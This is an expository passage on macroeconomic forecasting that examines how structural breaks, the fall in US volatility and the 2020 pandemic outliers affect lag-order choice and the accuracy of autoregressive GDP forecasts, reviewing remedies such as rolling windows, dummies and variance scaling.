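Actual changes in US trend growth have been much smaller. *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* (Clark and McCracken, 2007) cites Congressional Budget Office estimates that put potential growth at about 2.1% in 1991, 3.2% in 2001 and 2.75% in 2004. An unnoticed shift of one percentage point would raise the AR(1)'s RMSFE by about 2% and the AR(2)'s by about 1%, increasing the AR(2)'s advantage over the AR(1) from 2.1% to 2.9%.

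### Why an ignored shift favours longer lags

Once forecasters refit the model, the shift also distorts the coefficients. Take a series that is pure noise with a variance of 1, except that its average rises by $d$ halfway through the sample. Neighbouring quarters nearly always lie on the same side of the shift, so they tend to be both above or both below the full-sample average. This creates the same correlation, $c$, at every short lag:

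$$
c=\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4},\qquad \alpha_p=\frac{c}{1+(p-1)\,c},
$$

where $\alpha_p$ is the partial autocorrelation at lag $p$. For a shift of one standard deviation, the partial autocorrelations at lags one to four are 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.13. All four exceed the threshold of 0.10 for 100 quarters, so a forecaster comparing orders one to four would pick four, although the best order within each half is zero.

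The longer lags improve forecasts as long as the old data stay in the sample. The next table gives RMSFEs for this series, ignoring estimation error in the autoregressions.

| Forecast | RMSFE |
|---|---|
| AR(0), full-sample average | 1.118 |
| AR(1) | 1.095 |
| AR(2) | 1.080 |
| AR(3) | 1.069 |
| AR(4) | 1.061 |
| Average of the latest 9 quarters | 1.054 |
| Average of the 50 quarters since the shift | 1.010 |

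The AR(4) puts a weight of 0.125 on each of the last four quarters. In effect, it estimates the new average from one year of growth and moves the forecast halfway from the old average to that estimate. A plain average of recent quarters works better and needs no autoregressive terms.

Pesaran and Timmermann found the same distortion in simulations in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* (2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2005). They used an AR(2) with coefficients of 0.75 and −0.19, which sum to 0.56, and raised its average by about three quarters of a standard deviation. With 100 observations on each side of the shift, least squares overestimated the sum by 0.052 on average, compared with an underestimate of 0.014 without a shift.

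A shift in trend growth probably creates little spurious persistence in US data. A one-point shift is only 0.3 standard deviations, which produces a correlation of about 0.02 at each lag. The correlations in the data are 0.33 at the first lag and 0.26 at the second. Spurious persistence is a bigger risk in an economy whose trend growth has fallen by several points.

### How much old data to keep

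Dropping the data from before a break removes their bias but leaves fewer quarters for estimation. The trade-off is simplest for a forecast of average growth when growth is noise around that average. With $v_1$ quarters before the shift and $v_2$ after it, using only the later quarters is better if

$$
d^2>\frac{1}{v_1}+\frac{1}{v_2}.
$$

The rule for dropping data from before a break is the same as for adding a lag. The t-statistic for the difference between average growth before and after the break should exceed 1 on average. With 100 old quarters and a one-point shift in US growth, dropping the old quarters improves forecasts once about 13 new quarters are available. If successive quarters have a correlation of 0.34, the averages are less precise and about 31 new quarters are needed, which is nearly eight years.

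Pesaran and Timmermann studied the trade-off for autoregressions. For each case, they generated 50,000 artificial series with a single break at a known date. They fitted an autoregression of the correct order to between 10 and 100 observations after the break, plus up to 100 before it. The table shows some results for their AR(2), with each RMSFE divided by the error that would remain if the coefficients were known. In the last column, the standard deviation of the errors falls from 2 to 0.5.

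| Observations after the break | Observations before it | No break | Average rises | Volatility falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.192 | 1.185 | 1.138 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.052 | 1.092 | 1.230 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.014 | 1.087 | 1.078 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.031 | 1.031 | 1.026 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.022 | 1.029 | 1.064 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.010 | 1.044 | 1.046 |

Ten observations after a break are so few that adding 100 from before it reduces the forecast error, whether the break is a shift in average growth or a fall in volatility. With 50 observations after the break, it is best to keep a few older ones if the average shifted and none if volatility fell.

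Old data do more harm if the persistence of the series has changed. When an AR(1) coefficient rose from 0.3 to 0.9, adding 100 old observations to ten new ones raised the relative RMSFE from 1.13 to 1.30. A fall in persistence is less damaging because least squares tends to underestimate persistence in small samples, and the more persistent old data raise the estimate. When the coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.6, estimates from 20 new observations alone were too low by 0.125 on average. Adding five old observations cut that error to 0.003.

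Pesaran and Timmermann concluded that an expanding window is hard to beat after a shift in the average of the size they studied. In practice, forecasters also have to work out whether and when a break occurred, which gives them even more reason to be careful about discarding data.

A forecaster who discards old data should usually use fewer lags as well. In the simulations without a break, the RMSFE with ten observations was 19% above its minimum for the AR(2) and 15% above its minimum for the AR(1), though the two models were fitted to different series. By the earlier threshold, the second lag of US growth is worth including only with more than about 35 quarters of data, so a forecaster who starts afresh after a break should use an AR(1) for almost nine years. A forecaster who keeps the older data could reasonably use two lags during that time, or more if the shift in the average was large.

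### The fall in US volatility

US output became much steadier around the mid-1980s, at the start of a period economists call the Great Moderation. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2022) lists the Great Moderation, the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic among the main examples of instability in economic data.

Clark and McCracken's benchmark for GDP growth, an AR(2) fitted to real-time data, had an RMSFE about two thirds lower in 1985–2005 than in 1970–1984. This doesn't mean that the AR(2) had become a better model, because if all movements in growth shrink by the same proportion, every forecast error shrinks too and relative RMSFEs stay the same.

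But relative RMSFEs did change. In *(Un)Predictability and macroeconomic stability*, Surico, Giannone and D'Agostino examined 131 monthly US series using three common statistical methods, and also examined forecasts from the Federal Reserve's Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They found that the advantage of these forecasts over naive ones has declined markedly since the mid-1980s for several measures of inflation and real activity. Another version of the paper links the decline for real activity to the term spread's loss of predictive power.

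*Have economic models' forecasting performance for US output growth and inflation changed* (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2010) allowed the relative accuracy of models to vary over time instead of comparing fixed periods. Most predictors of output growth lost their value in the mid-1970s and were essentially useless in the last two decades of the sample. The result held for both revised and real-time data. If that dating is right, the loss began about ten years before volatility fell, so the fall in volatility can't be the only cause.

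Professional forecasters also lost part of their advantage over time-series methods. In 1970–1984, the RMSFE of their survey forecasts of current-quarter GDP growth was 2.57 points, 31% below that of the best time-series method in Clark and McCracken's comparison. In 1985–2005, it was 1.38 points, 14% below.

The number of recessions may explain some of these changes. The United States had four recessions between 1970 and 1984 but only two, both short and mild, between 1985 and 2005. Siliverstovs found that a model with two lags of growth forecast better than the average almost only in recessions, so past growth would look less useful in a period with few recessions even if the economy worked as before. None of these studies compares lag orders in the two periods, so they do not show whether the best order changed.

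Average squared error over a sample that spans both periods mostly reflects performance in the first. If errors fell by two thirds, squared errors fell by almost 90%. The 60 quarters of 1970–1984 would then contribute about 87% of the total squared error for 1970–2005, despite being only 42% of the quarters. A lag that helped in the 1970s could therefore reduce the full-sample error even if it has made forecasts worse ever since.

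The volatile years also affect estimation, but not equally for every coefficient. Suppose a forecaster has 60 volatile quarters followed by 40 calm ones, with a standard deviation three times as large in the volatile period. Their average growth rate is a noisy guide to the current average, but large movements in growth also reveal how one quarter relates to the next. For an autoregression with constant coefficients, the approximate costs, as shares of the current error variance, are:

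| Data used | Estimating the average | Each lag |
|---|---|---|
| 40 calm quarters | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All 100, equal weights | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| All 100, volatile quarters given less weight | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Keeping the volatile quarters and weighting all quarters equally more than doubles the error from estimating the average, but reduces the error from estimating each lag coefficient. By the same approximation, estimation adds a total of 9.2% to the forecast error of Pesaran and Timmermann's AR(2) with 100 volatile and 50 calm observations, close to the 9.4% in their simulation. If only the volatility has changed, the best approach is to keep all the data and weight each quarter by the inverse of its error variance. An extra lag then needs a partial autocorrelation of 0.10 to be worth including, compared with 0.16 if the forecaster discards the volatile years.

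### Remedies for instability

Clark and McCracken tested 86 ways of dealing with instability on 18 small vector autoregressions, each with one measure of output, one of inflation and one short-term interest rate. The methods included rolling windows, gradual discounting of old data, intercept corrections, coefficients that drift over time and averages of several forecasts.

For GDP growth, no method beat the AR(2) consistently in both 1970–1984 and 1985–2005. Several did in the first period, but in the second only models with drifting coefficients were more accurate, and only for forecasts a year ahead. A model that searched for breaks in its intercepts did well in the first period, but in the second its year-ahead output forecasts had root mean squared errors 60% above the AR(2)'s.

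Across output and inflation together, the most reliable methods averaged forecasts from different models, particularly a univariate model and a vector autoregression. One such average had an RMSFE about 6% below the benchmarks'. Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards values chosen in advance, also did well. For every model in the detailed comparison, estimating over rolling windows of 60 quarters gave less accurate forecasts on average than using all the data. Discounting old data and correcting the intercept gave an RMSFE about 15% above the benchmarks'.

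Intercept corrections did poorly because they add noise to the forecasts. Clark and McCracken added the average of the last four residuals to each forecast. After a lasting shift in average growth, those residuals have the same sign, so the correction removes the bias within about a year. But the average also adds noise with a quarter of the variance of a single residual, which raises the RMSFE by about 12% when there is no shift. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.34 and a typical error of 3.16 points, the correction improves forecasts only if average growth has shifted by more than 2.4 points.

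The evidence against rolling windows is weaker for small autoregressions. Each equation in a vector autoregression with four lags of three variables has 13 coefficients, while an AR(2) has three, so cutting the sample from 120 to 60 quarters should raise the vector autoregression's RMSFE by about 5% but the AR(2)'s by about 1%. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* is also more favourable to rolling windows. It found that breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of cases, that no method was consistently best, and that a simple rolling regression did well in many cases.

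A fixed window gives every quarter a weight of either one or zero. Artemova, Blasques and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of flexible rolling-window estimation and forecasting*, instead let the weights vary with the age of an observation or the state of the economy. For recessions they used

$$
w_t=\rho\,(1-Z_t)+(1-\rho)\,Z_t ,
$$

where $Z_t$ is 1 in recessions and 0 otherwise. A value of $\rho$ below 0.5 gives recessions more weight. They chose $\rho$ by cross-validation: they tried different values, forecast a separate stretch of data with each, and kept the value with the smallest error.

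Their main test used monthly growth in US industrial production. They fitted the models to data up to 1999, chose $\rho$ using data from 2000–2007, and forecast growth from January 2008 to June 2009, when the US was in recession throughout. The table compares the RMSFE of a weighted AR(1) with that of an ordinary AR(1).

| Data for fitting | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1999 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
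| 1975–1999 | 1.12 | 0.84 |

For the three-month forecasts based on 1950–1999 data, the chosen weight on each recession month was about 11 times that on an expansion month. In a separate test on the expansion of 2002–2007, the method gave recessions no weight and lowered the RMSFE by 2 to 3%. Artemova and colleagues also report large gains in forecast accuracy for unemployment and payrolls in the 2008–2009 recession, but their main results do not include GDP.

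The recession results partly reflect the choice of test period. Giving more weight to past recessions lowers the average growth rate built into the model, and lower forecasts tend to score better when the test covers only recessions. The main test also used NBER recession dates, which forecasters did not have at the time, although a forecast of the recession indicator could replace them.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. The 1950–1999 sample has 600 months, 85 of them in recession, but with the 11-to-1 weights it contains about as much information as 194 equally weighted months. The one-month forecast based on 1975–1999, which was less accurate than the ordinary AR(1), used more extreme weights that left the equivalent of only about 50 months out of 300. With 11-to-1 weights, 200 quarters of GDP data with the same share of recessions would have an effective sample size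 of about 65 quarters. An extra lag would need a partial autocorrelation of about 0.12 to be worth estimating, compared with 0.07 under equal weights.

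## The pandemic as a test of autoregressive benchmarks

In an ordinary recession, growth stays low for several quarters, so a weak quarter helps predict the next one. This pattern failed in 2020, when US GDP collapsed in the second quarter and then grew at the fastest rate on record in the third. Autoregressions made very large forecast errors in those two quarters, which also distorted the coefficients of any model fitted to them and dominated every average of forecast errors that included them.

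### A collapse followed by a rebound

Suppose that, roughly as in the United States, quarterly growth (not annualised) is 8.5 points below average in one quarter and 7 points above it in the next, with average growth before and after. The table gives the forecast errors of four models. The AR(1) has a coefficient of 0.34 and the AR(2) has coefficients of 0.28 and 0.18, close to the US estimates from before the pandemic.

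| Quarter | Growth relative to average | Constant-growth | AR(1) | AR(2) | No-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| Rebound | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 15.5 |
| One quarter later | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.4 | −7.0 |
| Two quarters later | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | | 121 | 176 | 162 | 362 |

All four models miss the collapse by the same amount, since past GDP contained no sign of it. Their errors differ in the rebound quarter. The AR(1) forecasts growth $0.34\times8.5=2.9$ points below average, so it misses by 9.9 points, while the constant-growth forecast misses by 7. The no-change forecast predicts a second collapse and misses by 15.5.

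The ranking reverses in an ordinary recession. If growth is 1.5 points below average for four quarters and then returns to average, the sums of squared errors are 9.0 for constant growth, 5.5 for the AR(1), 5.3 for the AR(2) and 4.5 for no-change. These figures leave out the usual noise in growth, which would increase the error of the no-change forecast most. Giving weight to the latest quarter reduces errors when several bad quarters come in a row, but increases them when a good quarter immediately follows a bad one.

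Over the four pandemic quarters, the AR(2) has an RMSFE about 4% lower than the AR(1), several times the theoretical gain from a second lag in normal times. Adding the second lag lowered the weight on the latest quarter from 0.34 to 0.28, and most of the gain comes from this lower weight rather than from the information in growth two quarters ago. In the rebound quarter, any model that put less weight on the latest quarter would have done better.

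The AR(1)'s error is even larger for the level of GDP. After the collapse, it forecasts further growth shortfalls of 2.9, 1.0 and 0.3 points and so on, totalling 4.4 points, which would leave GDP about 13% below its old path. A model in which GDP returns to a trend correctly predicts a rebound, but if 5% of the gap closes each quarter, it predicts growth only 0.4 points above average in a quarter when growth was 7 points above average.

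### The damage to the coefficients

Forecasters who refitted their models after 2020 had a second problem. With growth written as a deviation from its average, $x_t$, the least-squares coefficient of an AR(1) is

$$
\hat\beta_1=\frac{\sum x_t\,x_{t-1}}{\sum x_{t-1}^2}.
$$

Take 200 ordinary quarters with a variance of 0.64. The denominator is $200\times0.64=128$, and a coefficient of 0.34 implies a numerator of 43.5. The pandemic pair adds $-8.5\times7=-59.5$ to the numerator and $8.5^2+7^2=121.3$ to the denominator:

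$$
\hat\beta_1=\frac{43.5-59.5}{128+121.3}=-0.06 .
$$

Two of the 202 quarters have changed the estimate from modest persistence to a slight tendency to reverse. It would take another 73 ordinary quarters, or 18 years, to bring the estimate back up to zero, and about 134 years to bring it up to 0.17, half its old value.

The same two quarters appear in more rows of the regression when the model has more lags. The next table shows where they enter an AR(4). Dots stand for ordinary values.

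| Quarter being explained | Growth | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | −8.5 | · | · | · | · |
| Rebound | 7 | −8.5 | · | · | · |
| One quarter later | · | 7 | −8.5 | · | · |
| Two quarters later | · | · | 7 | −8.5 | · |
| Three quarters later | · | · | · | 7 | −8.5 |
| Four quarters later | · | · | · | · | 7 |

An AR($p$) has $p+2$ affected rows, so an AR(1) has three and an AR(4) has six. In the last four rows of the AR(4), the outcome is an ordinary growth rate, but it is multiplied by −8.5 or 7. If growth three quarters after the rebound is one point above average, that quarter subtracts 8.5 from the sum used to estimate the fourth autocorrelation, whereas a typical product of two ordinary quarters is around 0.6. By a rough calculation, about two thirds of the chance variation in the estimated fourth autocorrelation now comes from four such products.

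Even if every neighbouring quarter is exactly average, the later coefficients change, because each one depends on all the autocorrelations together. Using the US autocorrelations for the ordinary quarters, with 0.34 at the first lag, the AR(4) coefficients are approximately:

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary quarters | 0.29 | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| With the pandemic pair | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

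The first and third coefficients change sign. The partial autocorrelation at lag three rises from −0.03 to 0.07, which is the break-even value for a sample of 200 quarters. A researcher could therefore conclude from post-2020 data that a third lag is now worth including, even though ordinary quarters have not changed.

### The damage to the scores

Suppose a study scores 26 forecasts, with a squared error of 1 in 24 quarters and 64 in each of two pandemic quarters. The squared errors sum to $24+128=152$, and the two pandemic quarters account for 84% of that total. The RMSFE is 2.4, although the absolute error is only 1 in the other 24 quarters.

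The "best order" in such a study is the one that happened to forecast those two quarters best. An order would still rank above another if its errors were 5% larger in all 24 ordinary quarters but 1% smaller in the other two. Averaging absolute errors instead of squared ones reduces the problem but does not remove it, because those two quarters would still account for 40% of the total.

A significance test offers some protection against rankings driven by a few quarters. If two orders forecast equally well in 24 quarters and one beats the other by the same amount in each of the remaining two, the Diebold–Mariano ratio is 1.44, however large that amount is. A researcher who reports only RMSFEs could announce an 8% improvement that is not statistically significant.

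### Dropping the quarters

The simplest remedy is to leave the extreme quarters out when fitting the model. A forecaster can delete their rows or add a dummy variable for each one, equal to 1 in that quarter and 0 otherwise. The two methods give the same estimates because each dummy makes its row fit perfectly, so the row has no influence on the lag coefficients.

Dummies for the collapse and the rebound remove only two of the three affected rows in an AR(1). In the third row, an ordinary quarter has the rebound as its lag, which keeps the coefficient down at 0.25. Adding a third dummy brings it back to 0.34. An AR(4) has six affected rows and needs six dummies, so a fair comparison of orders one to four should drop the same six rows for every order.

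Replacing the extreme values avoids losing so many rows. One of the models in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) replaces outliers with pre-pandemic averages before extracting common factors from many series. In an autoregression, this would stop the two extreme values from distorting the estimates, both as outcomes and as lags, but it would also add two invented growth rates to the data.

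Researchers usually decide which quarters are extreme after seeing the forecasts, which gives them some freedom to favour one model. Dropping a quarter also treats it as containing no information. *Pandemic Priors*, which develops a Bayesian version of the dummy method, finds that the best setting discounts most, but not all, of the signal from the pandemic months.

### Scaling the variance

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, proposed giving the extreme observations less weight instead of none. Applied to an AR($p$), their model is

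$$
g_t=\beta_0+\beta_1g_{t-1}+\dots+\beta_pg_{t-p}+s_t\,u_t ,
$$

where $s_t$ is 1 before the pandemic and larger during it. The steps are:

1. Allow a separate value of $s_t$ for each of the first three periods of the pandemic.
2. Let the excess over 1 shrink by a constant factor $\rho$ in each later period.
3. Divide every term in the equation, including the constant and the lags, by $s_t$.
4. Estimate the coefficients from the rescaled data in the usual way.

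A row with $s_t=10$ then gets one hundredth of the weight of an ordinary row. In the example, factors of 13 for the rebound quarter and 7 for the next give an AR(1) coefficient of 0.33.

Lenza and Primiceri fitted a monthly vector autoregression with 13 lags to US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices. The estimated scaling factors were around 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. When they treated those months as ordinary data, the predicted responses to a shock became explosive. With scaling, the responses were very similar to those estimated from data ending in February 2020. They concluded that dropping the months is acceptable for estimating coefficients.

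Lenza and Primiceri object to dropping the pandemic observations because a model estimated without them produces forecast intervals that are too narrow during the pandemic. In the AR(1) example, the usual 95% interval is about ±1.5 points, but a factor of 7 would widen it to ±10. In 2020 they argued that ignoring the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the version published in 2022 they wrote only that it may do so.

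The weak point is the decay rate, which Lenza and Primiceri had to assume because in May 2020 there were no data on how fast volatility would fall. They centred it on 20% a month, but later estimates were much slower. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025), which applies the method to the common factors in quarterly data, obtained a $\rho$ of about 0.98. At that rate, a factor of 13 would still be about 9 five years later, and the AR(1)'s 95% interval for a single quarter's growth would be ±13 points. The study instead estimated a separate factor for each quarter from 2020Q1. Those factors jumped in the first half of 2020 and rose again in early 2021, which steady decay cannot reproduce.

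### Allowing for outliers in volatility

Both remedies so far require knowing when the disruption began. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, built a model that identifies outliers without being given their dates. They started from stochastic volatility, in which the size of the shocks drifts over time. The standard version treats every change in volatility as permanent, so one extreme month makes the forecast intervals very wide for years.

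They added a second multiplier to the volatility. It equals 1 in most months, but in any month there is a small probability that it takes a value between 2 and 20, for that month only. Their preferred version also has fat-tailed shocks, which allow for more frequent but smaller surprises.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an autoregression's ordinary volatility is known and 1% of quarters are outliers. By Bayes' rule, a quarter with an error of three standard deviations has a 9% chance of being an outlier, rising to 73% at four standard deviations and more than 99% at five. The model would therefore keep nearly all the information from an ordinary recession and almost none from the second quarter of 2020.

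Carriero and colleagues tested their models on 16 monthly US series. The version that allows for rare outliers fitted the pandemic period best and also did well in earlier volatile periods, while standard stochastic volatility fitted best in the calm years from 1985 to 2007. In forecasts for 1975 to 2017, their preferred version was modestly more accurate than the standard one. The method therefore loses little accuracy in normal times and needs no adjustment for the next crisis. But it is much more complicated than least squares, and a quarterly GDP series contains very few outliers with which to estimate how often they occur.

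They also pointed out a problem that changing the estimation cannot solve. An AR(1) forecast is the coefficient times the latest value, so an outlier in the latest value distorts the forecast even when the coefficient is right. In the example, a forecaster with the correct coefficient of 0.34 still misses the rebound by 9.9 points.

They tried treating the outlier as missing when making the forecast as well. An AR(1) would then replace the collapse with its own earlier forecast, which was average growth, and miss the rebound by 7 points. But this ignores the latest data just when they might signal a long slump. Carriero and colleagues also note in an earlier version of their paper that the resulting forecast distributions are strikingly tight, because the method ignores uncertainty about when outliers occur.

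### Stopping estimation before the pandemic

In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) used a vector autoregression with six monthly lags that combined eight monthly and three quarterly US series. They ended the estimation sample in January 2020 and published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, adding new data without changing the model or its coefficients.

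The first forecasts were poor. In April 2020 the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, but it fell by 9.4%. In May, using the April data, the model predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, but GDP regained that level within that period. The model made the same mistake as the AR(1) in the example, as both carried forward the persistence of past recessions.

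Re-estimating the model with the new data made its forecasts worse. When Schorfheide and Song did this in May 2020, the central forecast for late 2020 fell to more than 40% below the pre-pandemic level, compared with about 20% below with the old coefficients. From July 2020, the model with the old coefficients was about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

Schorfheide and Song then compared four treatments for forecasts made in 2021: using all the data, stopping in January 2020, dropping only March to June 2020, and scaling the variance. The central forecasts were similar, apart from some differences for GDP under scaling, but the intervals differed. Stopping in January 2020 gave the narrowest intervals, and dropping the four months gave slightly wider ones. Scaling gave intervals that they considered unreasonably wide, because the estimated volatility decayed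 too slowly. They recommended dropping the four months and keeping all later data.

Their evidence covers only 17 monthly forecast dates, too few for them to calculate summary scores, but it suggests that a simple treatment can work about as well as a sophisticated one for point forecasts, the only kind an RMSFE measures.

Freezing the coefficients becomes less attractive with time, though for a small autoregression the loss of accuracy depends on the length of the sample. By late 2026, freezing them excludes 27 quarters of data. For an AR(2) fitted to 240 quarters up to 2019, estimation error adds about 1.3% to the mean squared error, and adding all but six of the new quarters would reduce that only to 1.1%. With 40 quarters up to 2019, the same change would reduce it from 7.5% to 4.9%. Forecasters therefore have more reason to resume estimation when a country's GDP series is short, and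 also when they suspect that average growth has changed permanently.

### From vector models to a single autoregression

The main evidence for these remedies comes from vector autoregressions with monthly data. The algebra carries over, since giving a row less weight works the same way in any regression. Lenza and Primiceri note that their method adapts easily to other time-series models, and Artemova and colleagues apply observation weights directly to univariate autoregressions. These are the AR(1) coefficients in the example under each treatment:

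| Treatment of the pair | AR(1) coefficient |
|---|---|
| As ordinary data | −0.06 |
| Dummies for the two quarters | 0.25 |
| Dummies for all three affected rows | 0.34 |
| Variance scaled by 13 and then 7 | 0.33 |
| Estimation stopped beforehand | 0.34 |

For point forecasts, the choice between the last three hardly matters. The mistake to avoid is leaving the quarters in untreated.

The practical settings carry over less well to quarterly data. The months from March to June 2020 contain both the collapse and the start of the recovery, but in quarterly data the rebound appears in the third quarter. A forecaster who applied the rule literally, by deleting only the rows for the first two quarters of 2020, would keep the row that pairs the collapse with the rebound, and the coefficient would stay at −0.06.

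Scaling the volatility is also harder with a single series. In a vector autoregression, all the variables share one volatility factor, so each month supplies several residuals for estimating it, whereas an autoregression has only one residual per quarter. A separate factor for each quarter is then little more than a dummy variable, and the estimated forecast interval depends on a single residual.

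### The UNCTAD comparison across three crises

*Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (Hopp, 2022), a research paper for the UN trade body UNCTAD, compared 12 methods of estimating current-quarter US growth. The benchmark was an ARMA model, an autoregression that also uses past forecast errors, with its orders chosen by AIC. The test periods were 1972–1983, 2005–2010 and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021, each with at least one severe recession.

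Hopp made each estimate at five dates, from the first month of the quarter to two months after it ended, using only figures that would have been published by then. The table shows the ratio of each of four methods' RMSFE to the ARMA model's, at the earliest date and averaged over all five. An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences.

| Method | 1972–1983: earliest | Average | 2005–2010: earliest | Average | 2016–2021: earliest | Average |
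|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

On average, the ARMA model's disadvantage was far greater in the pandemic period than in the earlier two, but not in the earliest estimates. In those, the best method's RMSFE was 26% below the ARMA model's in 2016–2021, compared with 28% in 1972–1983 and 43% in 2005–2010. One month later, with another month of data from inside the quarter, the LSTM's RMSFE for the pandemic period had dropped from 74% to 19% of the ARMA model's. Most of the pandemic gap therefore reflects fresher information.

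Hopp found that the ARMA model was the most accurate of 12 methods between 2016 and the pandemic, a period in which growth stayed close to its average. The model then predicted large declines for the third quarter of 2020. Hopp refitted the autoregressive methods as new data arrived, which may have contributed to these predictions. US growth was already about two points below average in the first quarter of 2020, so the first and second quarters looked like strong persistence. Adding them to the 200 ordinary quarters of the example raises the AR(1) coefficient from 0.34 to 0.46, and the forecast for the third quarter falls from 2.9 to 3.9 points below average. Once the third-quarter rebound enters the sample, the coefficient drops to about zero.

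The comparison includes only one univariate model, so it can't be used to rank lag orders. It also leaves out the constant-growth forecast, which the stylised example suggests would have beaten the ARMA model in the rebound quarter.

### Accuracy before, during and after 2020

Schorfheide and Song advise scoring the first months of the pandemic separately, because later performance is a better guide to the future. Few studies do this for both an autoregression and a no-change (random walk) forecast. Attolico's thesis on Singapore makes the comparison possible, and the AR(3)'s RMSFE was about a third below the no-change forecast's before, during and after 2020. The stylised example gives a similar gap for the AR(1), 30% over four quarters, so even when the autoregression's errors were large, they were much smaller than those of the no-change forecast.

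Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn reported forecast errors for 2018 to early 2024 and separately for 2020–2022. In the pandemic years, no other method beat the automatic ARIMA benchmark in India, Mauritius or Vietnam, even when it had monthly indicators for the whole quarter. Taken at face value, this would be a strong result for a model that uses only past GDP.

The numbers behind it are hard to believe. In all six countries, the benchmark's reported errors are smaller in 2020–2022 than over the full period. For Mauritius, they are about 1% in 2020–2022 and 8% over the full period. If both figures are right, the benchmark missed by about 11% in a typical quarter outside the pandemic years.
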